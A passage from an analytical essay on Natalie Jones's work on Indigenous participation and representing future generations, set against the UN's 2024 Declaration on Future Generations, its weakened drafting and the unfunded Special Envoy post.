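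Natalie Jones does not take sides in her chapter, but it suggests where she would agree with each of them. Humphreys's complaint about a vague "we" is close to hers about Ord's "everyone". But she would probably not reject the appeal to future generations as he does, since her 2018 proposals depend on institutions that speak for them. She seems closer to Wewerinke-Singh and her co-authors, who want to keep the concept and connect it with justice in the present. She would probably also accept Emily Jones's point about neglected humans, given her attention to colonial history. Her view on other species is harder to guess, because both her texts on catastrophic risk are mainly about harm to people.

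Her later argument also raises a problem for the British proposals. A parliamentary committee that checked bills for their effect on future generations might consider only future Britons and approve a policy that moved the harm abroad. The 2018 recommendation that such bodies consider existential risks would only partly prevent this, because many policies harm people in other countries without threatening humanity as a whole.

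### From Indigenous peoples to future people

Jones has also studied people whom international institutions excluded during their own lifetimes. Her 2024 book, *Self-Determination as Voice*, begins with Deskaheh, a Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) leader who travelled to Geneva in 1923 to complain to the League of Nations that Canada had violated treaties. Canada and Britain objected, and the League never heard him in person. Indigenous leaders can now expect a welcome in many international bodies that deal with Indigenous rights.

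Jones asks whether this welcome has become a legal right. Self-determination, the right of a people to decide its own political future, was the legal basis for colonies to become independent. She argues that it also gives peoples a collective right to take part in international governance, because international organisations exert power over them. She thinks a customary right to be heard is arguably emerging, because so many states and organisations now include Indigenous peoples.

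Nicholson (2024), in *An Indigenous Right to Be Heard on the International Stage?*, admires Jones's survey but doubts some of her evidence that states accept the practice as law. Some of the statements Jones relies on refer only to the call for participation in the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which is soft law. Nicholson adds that trade and investment bodies still mostly exclude Indigenous peoples, so the practice may not be general enough. These objections don't defeat Jones's claim, which is only that the rule is arguable.

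Jones acknowledges that participation may achieve little. Indigenous peoples tend to have the largest role in the bodies with the fewest powers, and states usually keep the final say. She warns of an "illusion of inclusion", and in *Conclusion*, the book's last chapter (Jones 2024), she asks whether these arrangements partly serve to legitimise colonial structures. The pattern resembles her 2018 finding that politicians tolerate bodies for future generations as long as they are weak. Her evidence in the book comes from a much larger set of institutions, which makes the earlier finding more credible, although the book deals with how much influence participants have and the 2018 paper mainly with how long institutions last.

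Nicholson quotes Jones's hope that Indigenous experience might inform the questions of other "marginalized groups", but the legal argument does not transfer easily to future generations. Jones told Cambridge's Lauterpacht Centre for International Law that Indigenous representatives had interested her because, unlike other participants at a UN climate conference, they were trying to exercise collective rights. Self-determination belongs to peoples, and those born after 2100 do not collectively form one. A particular people outlives its members, however, so Haudenosaunee representatives can reasonably claim to speak for later Haudenosaunee. Their tradition of considering the next seven generations already requires this, but it cannot give most of the world's future population a voice.

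It is also hard to ensure that representatives of future generations really represent them. Jones found no case in which Indigenous organisations had to prove they were representative before taking part. This is tolerable when members of a community can protest against someone who misrepresents them, but people who do not yet exist cannot contradict or dismiss their representative. Some philosophers suggest choosing people whom future generations could reasonably be expected to accept, and looking for them in communities that climate change already harms. Such people know what a damaged climate is like, but they have no comparable experience of a catastrophe that has never happened, such as a pandemic from an engineered virus.

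Governments may also have less reason to listen to a representative of future people than to Indigenous peoples. Jones found that officials usually defend Indigenous participation by saying that Indigenous knowledge is useful, and she criticises them for treating it as a means to their own ends. Her 2018 paper noted that future people have nothing to offer in return. Their representative would therefore have to rely on the claim that their interests matter in themselves.

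## What has the UN done for future generations, and how does it look in the light of Jones's work?

In September 2024, UN member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations as an annex to the Pact for the Future. The Secretary-General also planned to appoint a Special Envoy for Future Generations to speak for people not yet born, but more than two years later nobody holds the post.

Jones knows UN negotiations well. She began reporting on environmental talks for an IISD news service in 2017, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Natalie Jones (Dr.)*. She does not appear to have published anything on the Declaration or the envoy, so every comparison with her work here is an inference, not her own view.

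### From Rio+20 to the Summit of the Future

The idea of a UN representative for future people is older than Jones's 2018 paper. A draft negotiated before Rio+20, the 2012 UN conference on sustainable development, included a promise to consider an ombudsperson or high commissioner for future generations. Governments removed the promise and only invited the Secretary-General to write a report. The 2013 report listed a high commissioner and a special envoy among the options, but governments adopted neither.

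Secretary-General António Guterres revived the idea in *Our Common Agenda* (2021), his plan for reforming the UN. He proposed an envoy, a declaration and a Futures Lab to assess the long-term effects of policies (Moorhouse and Balwit, 2021, *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)*). He also suggested that the Trusteeship Council should speak for future generations. The council supervised territories on their way to independence, and has had no work since the last, Palau, became independent in 1994. It is one of the UN's principal organs, so it would have carried more weight than an envoy. But giving it a new purpose would probably require amending the UN Charter, which any permanent member of the Security Council can block.

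In *Toward a Declaration on Future Generations* (January 2023), Hale, Moorhouse, Ord and colleagues asked for a "voice" for future generations in the UN, such as a special envoy or a high commissioner. They also wanted a forum where countries could compare how they protect future people at home, much as Jones and her co-authors had compared six national bodies. Hale and colleagues hoped that a declaration and the new institutions would be a "critical catalyst" for larger reforms, though they did not think a declaration would cure short-termism.

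Guterres made similar proposals that March in the United Nations' *To Think and Act for Future Generations* (2023), a policy brief that called for an envoy, better use of forecasting, a declaration and a forum of governments. According to the United Nations' *Declaration On Future Generations Summary of Dialogues* (2023), Guy Ryder, the UN's head of policy, told states that the forum would sit under the General Assembly and oversee how they carried out the declaration. The forum was the proposal closest to the parliamentary committee that Jones and her co-authors wanted for Britain, but it was dropped during the negotiations.

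### How states changed the text

Diplomats from Jamaica and the Netherlands led the talks on the Declaration. States contested every sentence for months, according to the Stimson Center's *Who Could Be the Special Envoy for Future Generations?* (2024). The table compares the United Nations' *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations*, the first full version, with the *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024).

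| Subject | Zero draft, March 2024 | Adopted text, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier commitments | "our obligations to future generations" | "our pledge to future generations" |
| Development | "rights of future generations to thrive in prosperity" | "opportunity for future generations to thrive in prosperity" |
| Technology | "Safe, secure and trustworthy technology and innovation" | "responsible and ethical use of science, technology and innovation" |
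| Envoy | "Encourage the Secretary-General to appoint a Special Envoy for Future Generations" | "Take note of the Secretary-General's proposal" for such an envoy |
| Follow-up | A choice of options, including an annual forum and an annual report | One review meeting and one report, during the session that opens in September 2028 |

The change from "obligations" to "pledge" shows how the text grew weaker. A pledge is a promise that a state chooses to make, while an obligation is something it must meet whether or not it still wants to. A lawyer could also have quoted "obligations" as evidence that governments consider themselves bound. The practical loss was small, because the drafters had traced the "obligations" to non-binding documents such as the 2030 Agenda, the UN's plan for sustainable development. But some governments evidently disliked the implication that they already owed something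 to people who do not yet exist.

Negotiators also removed all three references to the rights of future generations and wrote about their "needs and interests" instead. They kept a clear definition of future generations as "all those generations that do not yet exist ...". Eco-Business' *The United Nations wants to appoint a special envoy for future generations* calls this identical to the definition in the Maastricht Principles. So states accepted the Principles' definition of future generations, but not their claim that those generations have rights.

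States moved from encouraging the appointment of an envoy to being neutral about it. The General Assembly has said that "takes note" means neither approval nor disapproval. Guterres could still appoint an envoy on his own authority, but states had not promised to pay for one.

The commitment on technology deals more with access than with danger. States pledge to harness new and existing technologies and to "mitigate the associated risks through effective, inclusive and equitable governance at all levels". The rest is about narrowing digital divides, training people and transferring technology to other countries on mutually agreed terms. The zero draft included a call to manage risks safely, but the word "safe" is missing from both adopted passages on technology. States also dropped a promise to seek "a safer world without nuclear weapons", which was still in a later draft, the United Nations'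 *REV3 Declaration on Future Generations*. The Pact itself does contain a commitment to nuclear disarmament.

The Declaration would not give an envoy the explicit mandate on existential risks from technology that Jones and her co-authors recommended. States warn of "rising catastrophic and existential risks" in the Pact, but the words "catastrophic" and "existential" do not appear in the Declaration, and states left AI to the Global Digital Compact, the Pact's other annex. An envoy could still address the risk from engineered pathogens under the Declaration's general commitment on technology, but would not have to.

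### What a non-binding declaration can do

The Declaration is soft law. Surasky (2024), in *The Declaration on Future Generations*, describes it as a political, non-binding agreement. Nobody can sue a government for breaking it, and it does not oblige any state to spend money or change a law.

The Declaration can still affect the law indirectly. Judges may use non-binding texts to interpret binding rules, and Julia Sebutinde has already relied on the Declaration in her separate opinion at the International Court of Justice. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the Court said that General Assembly resolutions can sometimes provide evidence that a customary rule exists, depending on what they contain and how states adopted them. The Declaration's adoption by consensus strengthens the case for treating it as such evidence, but the changes made during drafting weaken it. Soft law can also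 lead to treaties. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was not binding in 1948, but states turned most of it into two binding covenants in 1966.

A declaration also gives officials tasks and campaigners a text to quote. The School of International Futures' *Why an UN Envoy for Future Generations Cannot Wait* reports that Generation Squeeze, a Canadian campaign group, wrote to Canada's UN mission asking it to support an envoy and citing the commitments states had already made.

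### Developing countries and other critics

The G77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that usually negotiates together with China, did not oppose the Declaration. It mainly wanted the UN to keep its earlier promises to people alive today as well. When states discussed an outline in September 2022, the G77 complained that diplomats had had too little time to study it and consult their governments. In April 2024 the G77 asked for the Pact to strengthen the 2030 Agenda. Uganda's ambassador, who spoke for the group that year, wanted the Pact to build on existing agreements about development and how to finance it, according to the Third World Network, a research and campaign group based in Malaysia.

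Most of these statements are about the Pact as a whole, but several changes to the Declaration fit them. The final text includes the right to development, the special challenges of African and least developed countries, and the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities on climate change. The zero draft contained none of these. Uganda's prime minister used the G77's summit statement, *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2024), to thank the diplomats who had led the negotiations.

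Russia made the last attempt to change the package, proposing an amendment to the Pact saying that the UN must not intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any State". African countries moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment, and their motion carried. States then adopted the Pact and both annexes by consensus (Global Policy UN Watch, *Down to the wire*, 2024), although Argentina dissociated itself from the Pact.

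Some critics thought the Declaration too weak. Surasky (2024), in *Declaration on Future Generations, Rev. 1*, examined the May 2024 draft and found that most of its twelve commitments repeated or adapted existing ones. Only one was both new and directly about future generations, and it merely promoted solidarity and dialogue between generations. He thought the drafters had avoided the hardest questions, including how to divide benefits and burdens between the living and the unborn, and how to represent future people effectively and not just formally. The adopted text does not answer those questions either. The Club of Rome's *With climate change now at our doors* (2024) called the summit's commitments superficial.

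### Why there is still no envoy

In October 2024 Ryder announced that Guterres would appoint the envoy "in the coming weeks". In *Future Generations in Global Governance*, Tilbury (2026) reports that UN officials prepared terms of reference and a budget, but in June 2025 the committee through which states control UN spending declined to fund the post. The proposed budget for 2026 also omitted it. Tilbury is a former commissioner for future generations in Gibraltar and supports the agenda, but her account agrees with the UN's own. The UN page tracking the promise, *Paragraph 32(a)*, attributes the delay to reform efforts and the UN's finances and describes the appointment as "temporarily on hold".

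Guterres had still not appointed an envoy by early December 2026, and his term ends on 31 December. The Security Council had held ten secret straw polls without agreeing on a successor, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). There was therefore no incoming Secretary-General to take a position. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led the latest poll, but two permanent members opposed her. In a speech to the General Assembly as a candidate, she invoked the Charter's promise to save future generations from war, the Namibian Broadcasting Corporation reports. That familiar line from the Charter's opening does not indicate whether she would appoint an envoy.

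Supporters have tried to carry out the Declaration without one. Jamaica and the Netherlands formed a Group of Friends of Future Generations, a coalition of states that presses for action. In 2025 they joined Kenya and the School of International Futures in holding discussions, including *The DFG and the World Social Summit* (2025), at which countries described what they were doing. The Secretary-General's office planned a network of contact officials across UN agencies. These officials will be able to follow eight common principles on future generations that a group of 19 UN bodies had already written. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) explains the principles.

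The largest response has come from the European Commission, which adopted a Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness in March 2026 and presented it as a contribution to the Pact. Tilbury contrasts its speed with the lack of progress on the envoy. The Commission promises to use forecasting more, create an index of fairness between generations and report on progress in early 2028, in time for the UN review. But many of the strategy's measures concern schooling, jobs, housing and mental health, and it makes it routine for the Commission to check how major proposals affect young people. The UN's definition of future generations does not include today's young Europeans, though they may well need this help.

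### How the envoy and the Declaration compare with Jones's criteria

The envoy would have very little power. *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait*, by the School of International Futures, summarises the terms of reference as helping states apply the Declaration, connecting it with other negotiations and promoting it within the UN. The envoy would have less authority than even the Welsh commissioner, and could not delay a decision as Israel's commissioner could or take a polluter to court as Hungary's did.

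The 2018 paper's account of what politicians tolerate suggests that states should have readily accepted an envoy this weak, but they refused to pay for the post. They were cutting the UN's budget at the time, so their refusal may have had more to do with money than with future generations. Still, posing no threat to politicians was not enough to get the post created, just as it was not enough to keep Britain's parliamentary group running when its funds ran out.

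An envoy's limited independence would be another weakness. The Secretary-General can dismiss an envoy at will, and needs the support of the Security Council's permanent members to be appointed and reappointed. A later Secretary-General could end the post without a vote, much as British ministers abolished the Sustainable Development Commission. A high commissioner, the alternative that Hale and colleagues mentioned, could be safer. The General Assembly created the High Commissioner for Human Rights by resolution in 1993, with a fixed term, and approves each appointment.

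An envoy might also be a first step towards a more secure institution. Ban Ki-moon, Guterres's predecessor, appointed a youth envoy in 2013, and in 2022 the General Assembly agreed to establish a permanent UN Youth Office. But future people can't campaign for an office of their own, as young people could.

The School of International Futures suggests that charitable donors could fund the envoy. This would avoid the budget committee, but the envoy would then depend on private donors, and some governments might suspect those donors of choosing the envoy's priorities.

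The Declaration does better on legitimacy, since nearly every government accepted it. The General Assembly has no parties, so the closest equivalent to cross-party support is support across regions, and the involvement of Jamaica, Kenya and the Netherlands is a good sign. However, governments can support a text much more easily than a post, and the budget decision came only nine months after the summit.

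The Declaration looks stronger when measured against Jones's 2023 chapter on inequality than against her 2018 paper. States promise to prepare for global shocks without making the poorest and most vulnerable bear a disproportionate share of the cost, which is close to what she asks of policies on catastrophic risk. But they do not say who should pay instead. The Declaration does not mention investment treaties or debt, two of the obstacles she stresses, though the Pact does cover debt. Aydoğan, Bonaccorsi and Schmidt report for IISD that Guterres's 2023 brief had argued that the needs of present and future generations "are not at odds", a claim close to Jones's own.

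Choosing a single envoy also raises a problem of fairness. The Mary Robinson Foundation – Climate Justice (2015) argued that an agency for future generations must not put the needs of future people in wealthy nations ahead of the immediate needs of people in developing countries. It therefore preferred a commission with members from different regions to a single commissioner. A commission would cost more and its members might often disagree, but it would fit Jones's chapter better than one person chosen by the Secretary-General.

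### Where the UN differs from a parliament

Most of the 2018 proposals for Britain involve checking bills before they become law. The General Assembly does not pass laws, and national governments decide whether to license a coal mine or a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses. Under the Declaration, the UN helps states think about the long term only "upon their request", and the governments most inclined to neglect future people are probably the least likely to ask.

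The Finnish committee's informal influence may also be hard to reproduce at the UN. Finnish MPs can persuade colleagues who then vote on the matter, whereas members of the Group of Friends can only lobby other diplomats, who take instructions from their capitals and usually move to another post after a few years. A majority in a national parliament can also overrule a reluctant minority, but UN negotiators who want consensus have to satisfy almost everyone, which helps explain how "obligations" became a "pledge".

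Longevity, one of the 2018 paper's three signs of success, is even weaker evidence at the UN. Israeli and Hungarian politicians had reason to weaken offices that got in their way, but a government can ignore a UN official it dislikes, so a UN office can last without having much influence. The Trusteeship Council still exists, though it has had no territories to supervise for more than thirty years.

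The UN has one advantage over the bodies that Jones and her co-authors studied. An envoy would have no reason to favour one country's descendants, whereas a national committee might. Governments can also agree to share the cost of reducing global risks mainly through international negotiations, so an envoy with a seat in those talks could be useful even without formal power.
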